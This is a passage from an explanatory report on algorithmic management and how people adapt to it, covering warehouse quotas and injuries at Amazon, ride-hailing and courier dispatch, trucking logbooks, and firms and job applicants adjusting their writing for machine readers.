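2. When a customer orders the charger, software chooses which picker will handle the order.
3. Software also chooses which shelf unit to send her and in what sequence the units arrive. A robot, such as the Hercules machines at the site in Kent, Washington, that Stroh (2026) toured in *Behind the scenes of Amazon’s automated Washington warehouse*, does the carrying.
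4. The picker finds the charger, scans it and puts it in a bin, which goes to a packer.
5. Software times the gap between each worker's scans, counts her items per hour and compares both with a target.
6. Software flags the slowest workers, and managers can see who has built up too much unexplained idle time. Either can lead to a warning.

*Order allocation, rack allocation and rack sequencing for pickers* (2019) treats the choice of picker, shelf and sequence as a mathematical problem. If one shelf unit holds a charger for one customer and a novel for another, giving both orders to the same picker saves a robot a trip. The picker sees only the shelves arriving. In his ethnography *The Warehouse*, Alessandro Delfanti argues that such systems move knowledge of the stock from workers to software.

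Call centres may be the only workplaces that monitor people as closely as these warehouses do, according to *Fulfillment of the Work Games* (2025). Amazon workers at robotic sites described their targets in interviews for *The “Injury-Productivity Trade-off”* (2024), a report by the Senate HELP Committee's majority staff under Senator Bernie Sanders. They had to stow up to 350 items an hour or pick up to 450. People sealing small envelopes by machine had to seal 600 an hour, or one every six seconds. One worker had to average 13 seconds or less between scans, including time spent stretching or in the toilet.

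Amazon denies having fixed quotas, and the wording matters because several US states now regulate quotas. In its reply to the committee, Amazon said it bases expectations on what each site's team is achieving that week, adjusted for the season. By that account, the target depends on the workers' own speed, much as the hypothetical delivery platform's deadline depended on how fast its couriers rode. If everyone speeds up to be safe, the next week's target can rise.

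Pickers could in principle all slow down together, but each has a reason not to. Amazon told the committee that the slowest 5 per cent of workers doing the same job at a site may face discipline, which rarely leads to dismissal. In a group of 200, ten people are always in the slowest 5 per cent, however fast the group works. In 2020 the rule applied only to those who also worked at half the expected rate or less, and the committee could not establish whether that limit was still in force.

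### Walking and standing

In a traditional warehouse, pickers walk around collecting the items for each order, as *Review of Autonomous Mobile Robots for the Warehouse Environment* (2024) describes. Some firms assign each picker a zone to shorten the walk. Where robots bring the shelves to them, pickers stand in one place.

Walking was tiring, but it gave pickers time between reaches. Suppose a walking picker collects 100 items an hour and a standing picker 300. Over nine working hours, the first makes 900 reaches and the second makes 2,700, using the same muscles each time. That ratio is realistic, since some Amazon workers at robotic sites reported targets two to three times as high as those elsewhere, according to George Mason University's *Warehouse automation hasn’t made workers safer* (2025). They also called the work "not physically exhausting" and better than at an older site, although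 the repetition left some of them burnt out.

### Fewer severe injuries and more minor ones

The George Mason article summarises "Lucy and the Chocolate Factory", a study by Gordon Burtch, Brad Greenwood and Kiron Ravindran. The title refers to an *I Love Lucy* scene in which two women try to wrap chocolates on a conveyor belt that speeds up. The study used data from more than 140 Amazon warehouses between 2016 and 2020, according to Such Science's *Warehouse Robots Cut Serious Injuries but Drive up Minor Ones, Study Finds*.

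Robotic sites had 40 per cent fewer severe injuries than traditional ones, but 77 per cent more non-severe injuries. Severe injuries were those that kept people off work, such as broken bones and bad falls. Non-severe ones included sprains and repetitive strain, which often led to lighter duties. The increase in non-severe injuries was especially large in busy periods such as the winter holidays. Robots take over heavy lifting and long walks, so people have fewer chances to fall or get hurt lifting, but the remaining workers repeat a smaller set of movements faster.

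Whether robots raise the total number of injuries depends on the mix of severe and minor injuries at traditional sites. If a traditional site had 5 severe and 5 minor injuries per 100 workers, those percentages would give a robotic site 3 severe and about 9 minor, raising the total from 10 to about 12. If the traditional site had 8 severe and 2 minor, the robotic site would have about 4.8 and 3.5, lowering the total from 10 to about 8.

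Amazon uses robots in warehouses that store smaller items, which are easier to lift, so the goods may account for some of the drop in severe injuries. Employers can also keep a back injury out of the severe category by giving the injured worker light work, even if the injury hasn't improved.

### The dispute over speed

In 2023 Amazon's warehouses recorded 6.54 injuries per 100 full-time workers, according to the Senate HELP Committee, compared with 4.8 for all US warehouses. Amazon prefers to compare itself with warehouses of more than 1,000 employees, where the rate was 5.4, because the buildings it includes average 1,400 employees. The committee replied that Amazon employs nearly 80 per cent of the people in that group, so the group's rate largely reflects Amazon's own.

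Amazon argued that if speed caused injuries, the two would rise together. Between 2019 and 2023 its deliveries got faster, while its rate of recorded injuries fell by 28 per cent and its rate of injuries that kept people off work for at least a day fell by 75 per cent. Starting from 2019 makes the improvement look larger, because the injury rate that year was 24 per cent higher than in 2017. Amazon also says that deliveries got faster because it stored goods closer to customers. If so, delivery speed is a poor guide to how fast a picker has to move. Injuries that kept people off work fell much more than the total, so milder injuries made up a growing share of recorded injuries, which resembles the pattern at robotic sites.

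When the pandemic began in 2020, Amazon's injury rate fell about 40 per cent below its 2019 level. An internal team called Project Soteria analysed records on about 423,000 workers to find out why. Amazon had paused discipline for slow work and allowed unlimited unpaid time off, and the team concluded that both changes had reduced injuries. It also found that at some sites a worker's risk of injury doubled after a first warning for working too slowly. Senior managers rejected the team's request to keep the changes and asked for ideas that would not hurt productivity.

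These findings are suggestive, but injuries may lead to warnings, since a worker in pain slows down. The pandemic also changed many other things in warehouses at the same time. Amazon says that its economists found the study flawed and that the company never used it. In Washington State, a judge heard six weeks of testimony in a case about safety citations and ruled that the state had not shown Amazon's pace of work to be hazardous. Amazon says the decision was upheld on appeal.

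In Project Elderwand, which began around 2021, an Amazon team estimated that pickers at robotic sites should handle at most 1,940 items in a ten-hour shift to protect their lower backs, or about 216 an hour excluding breaks. Pickers averaged 2,398 items a shift, and at some sites the number could exceed 3,000. The team calculated that the limit would reduce the risk of muscle and joint injuries by 19 per cent. It proposed that the workstation software stop assigning items to anyone working too fast until they had taken a break.

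Amazon did not adopt the limit and says a pilot showed that the breaks were ineffective. But the committee found that the team had planned the pilot to measure disruption to operations, with too few people to detect a change in injuries. An Amazon witness also testified that the software could not enforce the limit. The pilot is therefore weak evidence about whether picking fewer items would protect people's backs. Amazon did use software to steer work to comfortable heights, which it says reduced the cumulative forces on the lower back by an average of 5 per cent, and on the shoulder by 7 per cent.

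### How workers keep up

Amazon tells workers to fetch a step stool for high shelves and to lift anything over 50 pounds with a colleague. Workers told the committee that they often did neither, because both took time. A colleague who stopped to help could also lose time on her own record. "They all know no one does it that way," one worker said of the official method. Kleinberg and Raghavan's model of the teacher and the test fits this situation, because safe lifting slows workers down and the timer measures only speed.

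Other workers found ways to defend themselves against the records. Managers sometimes asked about idle time days or weeks later, when nobody could remember it, so one worker ran a timer on her watch and another carried a notebook. One man who had 48 minutes of idle time in a shift explained that he had needed the toilet several times. His manager excused 14 minutes and gave him a written warning for the other 34.

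Many workstations offer games in which a player advances by working faster. According to an internal Amazon system, people who used the games became 20 per cent more productive over time than those who did not, but people who enjoy working fast may also be more likely to play. Amazon says the games are voluntary and not intended to speed anyone up. One worker told the committee that the games broke the monotony but had taken a serious toll on her body.

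These accounts come from 135 interviews in a US workforce of more than 800,000, and people with injuries or grievances had more reason to come forward. They are good evidence that these things happen at Amazon, but they don't show how often.

Managers adapted too. Some recorded quiet periods in a way that kept those periods from lowering workers' rates. When Amazon paused warnings about speed in 2020, managers gave more warnings for behaviour, attendance and safety. Managers have also resisted a staffing algorithm, according to Shopifreaks' *Amazon warehouse managers don’t like an algorithm dictating their jobs*. They complained that it recommended cuts after a brief lull and pulled people away from urgent work. One asked whether it understood that a tall, heavy man and a small woman of 67 were not equally suited to the same task. Managers had been bypassing the system, and Amazon planned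 stricter enforcement.

### When packers ignored the algorithm

Alibaba's software tells packers which box to use and what order to put the items in, to minimise wasted space. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2022) found in *Predicting human discretion to adjust algorithmic prescription* that packers departed from these instructions for 5.8 per cent of packages. According to Dinalog's summary of the study, about three-quarters of the switches were to a larger box, and switching made packing take about 50 per cent longer.

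The researchers identified two reasons why packers switched boxes. Sometimes the packer had a better solution because she knew something the algorithm did not, such as that a coat would squash flat. At other times the instructions were too complicated. A packer who could not work out how to fit six items into a tight box, or did not want to, used a bigger one.

Sun and colleagues then trained a model to predict which packages would make a packer switch to a larger box, and adjusted the instructions for those packages in advance. They assigned orders at random to the old algorithm or the new one. Among the targeted packages, the new algorithm reduced the share that packers moved to a larger box from 29.5 to 23.8 per cent, and cut average packing time by 4.5 per cent. Miller (2020), in *New algorithm predicts and adjusts to human decision-making*, put the possible saving for Alibaba at more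 than $2.6 million a year.

Fewer switches may explain only part of the time saved. If a switch makes packing take 50 per cent longer, a drop in switches from 29.5 to 23.8 per cent would save about 2.5 per cent of packing time. Packers who used to struggle to fit everything into a tight box, but managed it without switching, may account for some of the rest.

Here the operator learned from people instead of steering them. The packers did not have to complain or bargain, because the researchers could see from records of their behavior where the instructions were impractical. But the packers had no say in the redesign, and the experiment measured packing time and box switching, not whether the job improved. With the new algorithm, packers still rejected the box for nearly a quarter of the targeted packages.

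### Who hands out the work

Workers may also care whether a person or a machine assigns their tasks. In *The Impacts of Algorithmic Work Assignment on Fairness Perceptions and Productivity* (2022), Bai, Dai and colleagues tested this with pickers at Alibaba, in an experiment covering 4,486 pick lists. Half the pickers received their lists from a machine and half from a person who was secretly following the same algorithm (WashU Olin), so the two groups differed only in where the lists seemed to come from.

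Warehouse workers thought an algorithm assigned picking lists more fairly than a person did, and those who got their lists from it were between 15.56 and 17.86 per cent more efficient, according to Delve's *The trust-building power of task-assignment algorithms*. Bai attributes the gain to this sense of fairness. A picker with a bad list may suspect a human supervisor of favouring friends. In fact, the algorithm was no fairer, since both gave out the same work. An employer could therefore get the same benefit from an algorithm that treated people badly. The title of *Experimental Evidence That AI-Managed Workers Tolerate Lower Pay Without Demotivation* (2025) points to a similar risk, and the paper notes that studies disagree about whether AI management makes people more productive.

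At Peru's environmental enforcement agency, assigning cases by algorithm reduced the share finished on time by 5 percentage points. In *Automated Assignment and Bureaucrat Productivity*, Ferreira and Cermeño León (2026) randomly gave analysts lists of cases drawn up by either a manager or an algorithm. Their finding is compatible with the Alibaba result because Bai and colleagues changed only the apparent source of the assignments, whereas the Peruvian experiment changed the assignments themselves. People may trust a machine to be impartial even when a manager who knows them would match the work to them better. Amazon managers likewise complained that they could match work to people better than their staffing software did.

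### Robots and people in late 2026

In 2019 Amazon had about 100,000 shelf-carrying robots, in 26 of its 175 warehouses. By October 2026 it had a million robots of all kinds and 1.6 million workers, according to Spider's Web's *W Amazonie pracuje już milion robotów i 1,6 mln ludzi. Na razie* (2026). Koetsier (2026), in *Amazon’s HR Leader On How Robots Will Work With Humans*, estimated that Amazon might have as many as 1.5 million robots, roughly one for each employee. The company still employs many people in its warehouses, although one person had told the Senate committee that it planned to automate them by 2025.

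Some newer machines require less preparation of the warehouse or of their users. Staff can now direct Proteus, a mobile robot, in plain language (Dent, 2026, *Amazon's new Proteus warehouse robot is fully autonomous*). Another new system, Blue Jay, coordinates several robotic arms. Amazon announced it in October 2025 but had stopped using it in its operations by February 2026, according to an update to Greenawalt's *Introducing Blue Jay and Project Eluna* (2025). The company said it would keep using the underlying technology.

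At an Amazon site in Tracy, California, hundreds of robots carry goods, sort parcels and move carts. Stenlund (2026), in *Robotar dominerar på Amazons lagergolv*, reports that Amazon still needs staff there, and that more of their work is now monitoring, maintenance and troubleshooting. A technician who can stop and repair a robot has some control over it, but a picker at a station still has to keep up with the shelves that robots bring.

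## How did drivers and couriers adapt to dispatch algorithms?

Unlike warehouse pickers, drivers who get jobs through an app can often decide when to work, where to wait and which jobs to refuse. Many drivers learned to make these choices well, but the firms that run the apps could change the rules they had learned. When deadlines were tight, couriers also saved time by breaking traffic laws.

### What the software decides

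*The Gender Earnings Gap in the Gig Economy* (Cook, Diamond and colleagues, 2018) describes how Uber's software handled a ride in Chicago in 2017. It sent the passenger's request to a nearby driver, who saw the pickup location and had a short time to accept. If she declined, the request went to another driver. She earned $1.70 per trip, plus 20 cents a minute and 95 cents a mile, so a five-mile trip lasting 15 minutes paid $9.45. When cars were scarce, the software multiplied this by a "surge" factor. With a factor of 1.4, the same trip paid $13.23. Afterwards, driver and passenger rated each other from one to five stars.

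Food delivery adds deadlines and a choice of route. Meituan, China's largest food-delivery platform, usually gives a courier three to five orders at once. Five orders mean ten stops, and a courier who collects each meal before delivering it could make them in 113,400 sequences. The software picks a sequence and sets a time limit for each order.

Operators enforce their rules by cutting workers' pay or closing their accounts (deactivation). According to an investigation by the Chinese magazine *Renwu*, translated by the website Chuang (2020), Meituan's part-time couriers lost half their fee if they were even a minute late. Meituan also asked couriers at random for a photo showing their helmet, uniform and badge. They had five minutes to stop and take it, and those who failed the check could be fined up to 1,000 yuan or permanently banned.

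Drivers and couriers have to infer much of how this system works. Uber drivers in Britain can't see what a passenger paid for a trip, and Uber forbids them to ask. They also don't know whether refusing a job will bring them fewer offers. One Chinese courier discovered during an argument with a customer that the customer's phone showed a delivery time ten minutes earlier than the deadline on his own.

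### What experience was worth

Cook and colleagues studied more than a million Uber drivers in the United States. Drivers who had completed over 2,500 trips earned 14 per cent more per hour than those with fewer than 100, partly because they had learned where and when to drive and which trips to accept or cancel. Among equally experienced drivers, those who worked at least 30 hours a week earned 7 per cent less per hour than those who worked under ten, probably because part-timers could stick to the best-paid hours.

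Driving faster also raised earnings, because drivers could start their next trip sooner. But the researchers, one of whom worked for Uber, found no evidence that drivers sped up in response to this incentive.

These drivers were learning a simple public formula that was the same for everyone. Knowing that Friday nights near the bars paid well stayed useful as long as Uber kept the formula.

### When Uber changed the formula

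In Britain, Uber used to base fares on time and distance and keep a fixed share, first 20 per cent and later 25. In February 2023 it began introducing dynamic pricing, first in London. Software now sets the passenger's fare and the driver's pay separately for each trip, using some factors that Uber does not disclose.

*Not Even Nice Work If You Can Get It* (Binns, Stein and colleagues, 2025) compared drivers' pay before and after the change. The researchers worked with Worker Info Exchange, a non-profit that helps drivers use data protection law to obtain their records, and 258 drivers shared data on more than 1.5 million trips.

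Uber drivers' average pay, adjusted for inflation, fell from £22.20 an hour in the year before dynamic pricing to £19.06 in the year after. These figures include unpaid time spent waiting for jobs and don't subtract the cost of running a car. Excluding waiting time, pay fell only from £37.01 to £35.91 an hour. The two sets of figures imply that drivers spent about 60 per cent of their working time on jobs before the change and 53 per cent after it, so longer waits account for most of the loss.

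Dynamic pricing may not have caused those waits. Drivers blamed a recruitment drive that had put more cars on the road, and Binns and colleagues say they cannot separate the effect of the new pricing from other changes. Their volunteers may also have had more trouble with Uber than most of its roughly 100,000 British drivers. Still, 93 of the 114 drivers with records for both years earned less per hour after the change, so the fall in hourly earnings wasn't just a result of new drivers joining the sample.

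When the press reported that Uber had kept as much as 47 per cent of some fares, a spokesman replied that this was not true of weekly averages and that the company's share had been stable for years. Binns and colleagues found that Uber's average share was still 25 per cent. But an average of percentages can stay the same while the division of the money changes. If Uber takes 10 per cent of a £10 fare and 40 per cent of a £40 fare, its average share is 25 per cent, yet it keeps £17 of the £50, or 34 per cent.

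Uber's share tended to be larger on expensive trips. The amount Uber kept after paying the driver rose by 38 per cent, from £8.47 to £11.70 per hour of trips, although the earlier period included the pandemic.

The researchers also tested whether old experience still helped. They trained a statistical model on one year's trips and used it to predict pay in another year, with a score of 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for predictions no better than guessing the average. A model trained on 2021 trips scored 0.84 on 2022 trips, but one trained on 2022 trips scored −54 on 2023 trips. A model trained on 2023 trips scored 0.89 on 2024 trips, so the new pattern could be learned.

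A model trained on 2017 data scored 0.79 on 2023 data, and it should have failed if all the old patterns had gone. Other models' failures are therefore weaker evidence than they appear that dynamic pricing made drivers' knowledge useless. Uber also changed how it recorded fares in early 2022, which may explain some of those failures.

Drivers may find it harder to learn future dispatch rules from one another. In February 2024 Uber's chief executive told investors that the company was focusing on "offering the right trip at the right price to the right driver", based partly on each driver's past behaviour. If two drivers get different offers for that reason, a tip that works for one may not work for the other.

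### Attempts to outwit the software

Surge pricing gives drivers a reason to make cars look scarce. Lindsey Cameron, who studies ride-hailing at the Wharton business school, told Knowledge at Wharton that some drivers turn the app off and on, or decline several rides in a row, to try to push prices up.

Logging off to trigger surge pricing works better in a group, because a single driver has little effect on the price. Suppose 40 drivers are waiting at an airport when 20 passengers request rides. If 30 drivers log off together, only 10 cars remain for the 20 passengers, so the software raises the price and the drivers log back on. But each driver would do better to stay online and take the first expensive ride while the others wait. An operator can also weaken the tactic by separating drivers' pay from fares, as Uber did in Britain, because a higher fare may not then raise drivers' pay.

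Refusing badly paid jobs has a similar weakness, since the software can offer them to someone else. Some British drivers thought newcomers were accepting jobs that experienced drivers turned down. In Binns and colleagues' data, drivers whose pay held up under dynamic pricing had accepted slightly more of their offers than the others, so the data show no sign that refusing jobs helped drivers earn more. On Meituan, part-time couriers who refuse too many orders get fewer to choose from.

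Some drivers for Amazon Flex, which pays people to deliver parcels and groceries in their own cars, got more work by appearing closer to pickup points than they were. According to Bloomberg's *Amazon Drivers Are Hanging Smartphones in Trees to Get More Work* (2020), people near Chicago hung phones in trees close to delivery stations and Whole Foods shops, and drivers synced their own phones with them so that the software treated them as if they were right outside. Fortune (2020) reported that the routes took two to four hours and paid $18 an hour. Like trading firms that rent space on the roofs of exchanges, these drivers were paying to be slightly closer than their rivals, and they gained routes only by taking them from other drivers.

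The trick stopped working within days of the story. In Bloomberg's *Amazon Drivers Say Smartphones-In-Trees Scheme Has Been Thwarted*, drivers in several cities described a sudden change in how Amazon assigned routes, and some said they were getting more routes. Amazon could end the scheme without finding the people behind it because it controlled the rule they were exploiting.

### Shorter deadlines in China

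For its 2020 investigation, *Renwu* spent six months interviewing about 30 couriers, along with managers, police officers and researchers. A former manager of a Meituan delivery station said the longest time allowed for a three-kilometre delivery fell from an hour in 2016 to 45 minutes in 2017 and 38 minutes in 2018. At Meituan's rival Ele.me, one Beijing courier's limit for two kilometres fell from 32 minutes to 30 in October 2019.

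Couriers kept up by speeding, running red lights and riding against traffic. One in Shanghai estimated that riding the wrong way saved him five minutes per delivery. Another thought he could deliver only half as many orders if he obeyed every traffic law. Meituan's navigation sometimes gave couriers walking directions, which ignore the direction of traffic, and it routed one courier the wrong way for nearly two kilometres.

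The Beijing courier had obeyed the rules when he started, and lost pay every day for being late. He blamed himself, thinking he wasn't suited to the job. As he gained experience, he was late less often, and riding against traffic stopped bothering him, especially when other couriers were doing it too.

*Renwu* reported that couriers' own data helped push them to deliver faster. When couriers meet a deadline by running red lights, the records show only that they were on time, and software trained on those records may predict that a shorter deadline is feasible. The hypothetical delivery platform whose deadlines kept falling followed a known rule of this kind, but Meituan and Ele.me refused to discuss their algorithms with *Renwu*. The station manager remembered Meituan sending three separate notices of the cuts, so people at the company may have chosen them. Competition also gave both platforms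 a reason to promise faster delivery, whatever their data showed.

Both couriers and the police officers who stopped them said that deadlines led to dangerous riding. The link from deadlines to accidents is plausible, but it is harder to measure and less well supported. In the first half of 2017, a courier was killed or injured in Shanghai about every two days. Sun Ping, a researcher at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, considers shrinking time limits the main cause of the rise in accidents. But the number of couriers and orders was also growing, and *Renwu* gives no accident rate per delivery.

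Customers adapted too. One man in Shanghai used to watch a 45-minute television episode while he waited for his salad. Once delivery usually took 26 minutes, he found a wait of just over 30 minutes unbearable and called the courier five times.

Some of the pressure on couriers came from managers rather than software. Meituan's system stopped sending orders to any courier who already had 12, but in heavy rain a manager could assign more by hand, up to 26. An Ele.me manager said such interventions were meant to make couriers work at the limit of their ability.

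The day after the investigation appeared, Meituan apologised and promised couriers eight more minutes per delivery, along with lower penalties and longer limits in bad weather, according to Caixin Global (2020). How much eight minutes helps depends on how a platform sets its next deadline. On the hypothetical platform, a single extension would gradually disappear, whereas always adding eight minutes to the latest average would raise the stable deadline from 40 minutes to 56. Ele.me let customers offer to wait five or ten minutes longer, and critics accused it of shifting its responsibility onto them. (Chinese regulators later made rules of their own.)

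Couriers also had to plan around the police. In Shanghai's Pudong district, they had to wear numbered electronic vests, and they lost their registration or their job after 36 penalty points. Riding without a vest cost 12 points and riding against the traffic cost 3. *Renwu*'s reporters watched one avenue and found that over 70 per cent of couriers wore the vest when the police were busiest, though some still broke traffic laws while wearing it. Far fewer wore it after dark, when the officers had gone home.

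### Truckers and electronic logbooks

American truck drivers may drive only a limited number of hours a day, and they used to record their hours in paper logs that were easy to falsify. Since 18 December 2017, the government has required nearly all of them to use an electronic logging device. Like a dispatch algorithm, the device makes drivers plan around a clock they cannot change, though it doesn't assign jobs.

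Suppose a driver paid by the mile used to drive 720 miles in 12 hours, at 60 miles an hour, but recorded only 11 hours. If the device limits her to 11 hours, she covers 660 miles at the same speed. To earn what she did before, she would have to average more than 65 miles an hour.

*Unintended responses to IT-enabled monitoring* (Scott, Balthrop and Miller, 2021) used millions of roadside inspections from January 2017 to September 2018 to study how drivers responded. The largest carriers had installed the devices years earlier, so the study could compare these carriers with smaller firms that had to change.

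The researchers gave figures by size of firm in MHL News' *Did the ELD Mandate Reduce Accidents?*. Before the rule, inspectors found deliberate violations of the hours limits in 10.6 per cent of inspections of independent owner-operators. This fell to 6.0 per cent once strict enforcement began in April 2018. Meanwhile, violations for unsafe driving, such as speeding or following too closely, changed as follows between 2017 and 2018:

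| Type of carrier | Change in weekly unsafe-driving violations |
|---|---|
| Independent owner-operators | +43.4% |
| Carriers with two to six trucks | +18.6% |
| Large carriers | +6.5% |

These are simple comparisons between years. A summary of the published study by the University of Arkansas gives a smaller increase of 26 per cent for single-truck carriers, alongside a 43 per cent fall in their hours violations. Criminologists call this pattern offence displacement, meaning that people who can no longer break one rule break another instead. Here the device measures hours, but catching speeding still depends on someone watching the road.

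The government had predicted that the devices would prevent 1,844 crashes a year. Scott and colleagues found that crashes at small firms did not fall relative to those at large firms, and may have risen. This evidence is weaker than the evidence on violations, because road conditions and other drivers also affect crashes, and the data cover only the first nine months of the rule.

Critics argued that the study should have looked at crashes caused by fatigue, which the rule was meant to prevent. Balthrop replied in *ELD Mandate* (Lockridge, 2022) that such crashes are hard to measure, and that a driver whose dashboard shows 20 minutes left has a strong incentive to rush. Such deadlines may also help explain why Chinese couriers and American truckers sped up while Cook and colleagues' Uber drivers apparently did not. A courier could lose half her fee for being one minute late, while a slightly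 slower trip cost an Uber driver only a little money.

Small trucking firms found it harder to comply safely. Large firms can leave trailers at a customer's warehouse and collect them once full, but an owner-operator has to wait during loading while her permitted hours run down. Scott and colleagues therefore suggest making the hours rules more flexible.

### Small choices and consent

Many of the 63 ride-hailing drivers Cameron interviewed over five years told her they really liked the work, though she had expected to hear about exploitation (Knowledge at Wharton describes the study). Her explanation starts with how often drivers make choices. In a typical shift, a driver may complete only a dozen rides but interact with the software more than a hundred times. Many of these interactions let the driver decide, for example, whether to accept a ride or move to a busier area.

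In a later paper, Cameron divides drivers' tactics into engagement (following the software's suggestions) and deviance (manipulating the information it has about them). Both make drivers feel skilful and keep them working, which is what the company wants. Cameron calls the result a "good bad job", one whose enjoyable parts distract people from low security and a lack of control over pay.

Cameron's argument explains why a driver who outwits the app may be no closer to leaving it. But if following the rules and breaking them both count as consent, little that a working driver does could be evidence against the theory. Ellul's claim that all resistance belongs to the system had the same weakness. Cameron does allow that drivers can withdraw their consent, and describes that consent as fragile because they are contractors who can move between apps.

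Drivers may also like the work simply because the hours are flexible. Cook and colleagues cite two 2017 studies which found that drivers value this flexibility, and their own results suggest that it can raise hourly pay for people who work only at the best times. A parent who drives while her children are at school gets something a fixed shift would not give her, so her satisfaction is not a sign that the app has fooled her.

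People's flexibility depends on their contract and their savings. Meituan's full-time couriers work fixed shifts, and during a typhoon in 2019 an Ele.me station in Shanghai refused all leave for three days. A driver who needs 50 hours of work a week to pay her rent cannot work only the best-paid hours. People who found the work intolerable may have quit before researchers could interview them.

Drivers who choose their own hours still have no say over the pay formula. When one British driver complained about Uber's share of a fare, the company replied that he had seen the price and accepted it by taking the job. Another said that drivers had agreed to dynamic pricing "because we do not have any other option". Some would give up some flexibility for steadier work. At a workshop with Binns and colleagues, one driver proposed that Uber introduce set hours or advise drivers when to work, so that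 they would spend less time waiting unpaid.

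## How do people write and speak when a machine is the reader?

Investment firms use software to read company reports, employers use it to assess applicants, and some shoppers ask an AI system what to buy. Companies, applicants and sellers have changed what they write to suit this software, often without knowing how it evaluates them.

### Company reports

US-listed companies must file quarterly and annual reports with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which publishes them online. In *How to Talk When a Machine is Listening?* (2020, published in a journal in 2023), Cao, Jiang and colleagues used the SEC's download records to test whether companies write differently when they expect machine readers. They counted a visitor as a machine if it downloaded reports from more than 50 companies in a day or was listed in the records as a web crawler. By this measure, machine downloads rose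 from 360,861 in 2003 to about 165 million in 2016, and from 39 to 78 per cent of all downloads. Several of the heaviest downloaders were hedge funds that trade with computer models.

The researchers used downloads of a company's reports over the previous year to estimate how many machine readers it could expect. They also scored how easily a program could process each report, for example by separating tables from text and extracting the numbers. When expected machine downloads were one standard deviation higher, this score was up to 0.24 standard deviations higher, enough to move a report from the 50th percentile to about the 59th. Other downloads showed no such relationship, which suggests that companies weren't just tidying up any report that attracted many readers.

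Investors might also have chosen companies whose reports were already easy to process. To allow for this, the researchers looked at how many people had information technology degrees in the places where each company's investors had their headquarters. Most investors had chosen their locations long before they used AI, so a company's formatting can't have influenced that choice. Reports were still more machine-readable when a company's investors were in places with more of these graduates, though the effect was half as large.

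### A new list of negative words

Software can judge the tone of a report simply by counting its negative words. Researchers had long used a general list from a Harvard psychological dictionary, but nearly three-quarters of the words listed as negative, such as "liability", are usually neutral in finance. In 2011 Loughran and McDonald published a list made for financial documents, which became a standard tool for researchers and investment firms.

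After 2011, companies that expected many machine readers began to avoid the words on the new list. An increase of one standard deviation in expected machine downloads was associated with about one fewer listed word per 1,000, compared with an average of 16 per 1,000. Before 2011, use of these words had followed the same trend in companies with many machine readers as in those with few.

The timing is good evidence that the list caused the change. Companies had less bad news to report as they recovered from the financial crisis, but that alone would not explain why the change was larger at companies with many machine readers, or why those companies avoided words on the new list but not words on the Harvard one. The result held when Cao and colleagues allowed for restructurings, corrected accounts and forced departures of chief executives. Finance papers are published after long and unpredictable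 delays, so the list is unlikely to have come out just as companies were about to change their language anyway.

The date is imprecise because a draft of the paper had been online since 2009, though few researchers cited it before 2011. The download records also don't show what the software did with a report, and nobody observed managers editing one. However, differences between companies provide indirect evidence of a motive. Companies about to raise money, which had more to gain from a favourable reading, avoided the listed words more, while those in industries with a high risk of lawsuits, where a misleading report could be costly, avoided them less.

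"Restructuring", "termination" and "restatement" were among the words that declined most, each by less than one use per report. Companies with many machine readers used the negative words on the Harvard list as often as before, or slightly more often, so some may have replaced one negative word with another. A person reading such a report would get the same bad news, but a program counting words from the new list would rate it as more positive.

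### Whole sentences and voices

A word list is easy to get around because it ignores context. BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018, accounts for word order and how words affect one another. Cao and colleagues used a version trained on financial documents to find negative sentences in the section of annual reports where managers discuss results. After 2018, companies whose investors had more AI expertise reduced their share of negative sentences more than other companies did.

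This second test makes it less likely that the 2011 result was a coincidence, and it suggests that companies can also adapt to software that is harder to influence by swapping single words. But the test covers only 2016, 2017 and 2019, so just one year of reports came after the release. The SEC's download records ended in 2017, so the researchers had to infer machine readership from investors' job advertisements and locations.

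Some managers have also changed how they speak. Luke Ellis, the chief executive of the investment firm Man Group, took coaching to avoid phrases that software might pick up. Cao and colleagues used software to rate managers' voices in 43,462 earnings calls between 2010 and 2016. When expected machine downloads of a company's reports were one standard deviation higher, managers sounded 0.28 standard deviations more positive and slightly more excited. The result barely changed after allowing for better-than-expected earnings, which would naturally make managers sound happier. But this test had no equivalent of the 2011 word list, so it can't show that managers changed their voices because of the software. The data also showed only how many machines had downloaded the reports, not whether any had analysed the calls.

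Current language models can read a whole annual report at once, but they may not weigh everything in it. *Reading Is Not Using* (2026) examines whether a fact that a model can find on request also affects its judgement of a company. If it doesn't, a company could disclose bad news in full and still get a favourable assessment.

### Job applicants

Applicants usually know much less about the software assessing them than a company does when it has a published word list. In *AI assessment changes human behavior*, Goergen, de Bellis and Klesse (2025) ran 12 studies with 13,342 people on how people present themselves when they think an AI will assess them. Participants described themselves as more analytical and less intuitive because they assumed an AI would value this.

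In one experiment, 513 people imagined applying to a college that would assess how they approached a task. Those who expected an AI assessor rated their approach 6.00 out of 7 for being analytical, compared with 5.59 for those who expected a human. The difference was 0.44 standard deviations, enough to move a typical applicant from the 50th percentile to about the 67th. Those who expected an AI also rated themselves lower for intuition (4.20 compared with 4.82).

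People making imaginary applications have nothing at stake, so the researchers also tested real ones. They advertised two event-planning jobs on the freelancing site Upwork that differed only in whether an AI or a human would assess applicants. The 278 applicants rated themselves from 1 (strongly intuitive) to 7 (strongly analytical). The average was 4.41 for the AI-assessed job and 4.02 for the human-assessed one, but the researchers could not fully randomise who saw which advertisement.

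A larger experiment did assign people at random to expect assessment by an algorithm or by a person. It offered 1,789 people a chance to join a paid research pool and asked them to rank four analytical and four intuitive qualities by how well each described them. The ranks of the analytical qualities add up to 10 if they take the top four places and 26 if they take the bottom four. The median total was 16 for people who expected an algorithm and 18, the midpoint, for those who expected a person. This is a small effect, equivalent to moving one analytical quality up two places.

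The change seems to come from what people believe about AI rather than from anything the software does. When Goergen and colleagues asked participants to consider whether their expectations about the algorithm might be wrong, the participants presented themselves much as they would to a human. Far more people dropped out of this group, mostly at the writing exercise, so those who stayed may have been unusually thoughtful. The traders in the bubble experiment likewise reacted to the mere possibility that a program was present.

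Adding a human didn't fully remove the effect. Some employers say that an AI makes the first selection and a person makes the final decision. People who were told this scored 19 on the ranking task, compared with 18 for those told that only an AI would decide and 20 for those told that only a human would.

Exaggeration can change which applicants an employer chooses, because people don't all exaggerate by the same amount. The effect was stronger among younger people. In one study, the researchers imagined an employer who accepted anyone with an analytical score above 6, and calculated that 27 per cent of participants would get the job only if an AI assessed them. That figure depends on an invented cutoff, and people close to it might cross it just by answering on a different day. Participants also described themselves as less analytical when nobody was assessing them, so their answers to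 the AI were further from their ordinary self-description than their answers to a human. An employer that wants honest answers might do better to explain what its software measures than to announce only that it uses AI.

### Product titles for shopping agents

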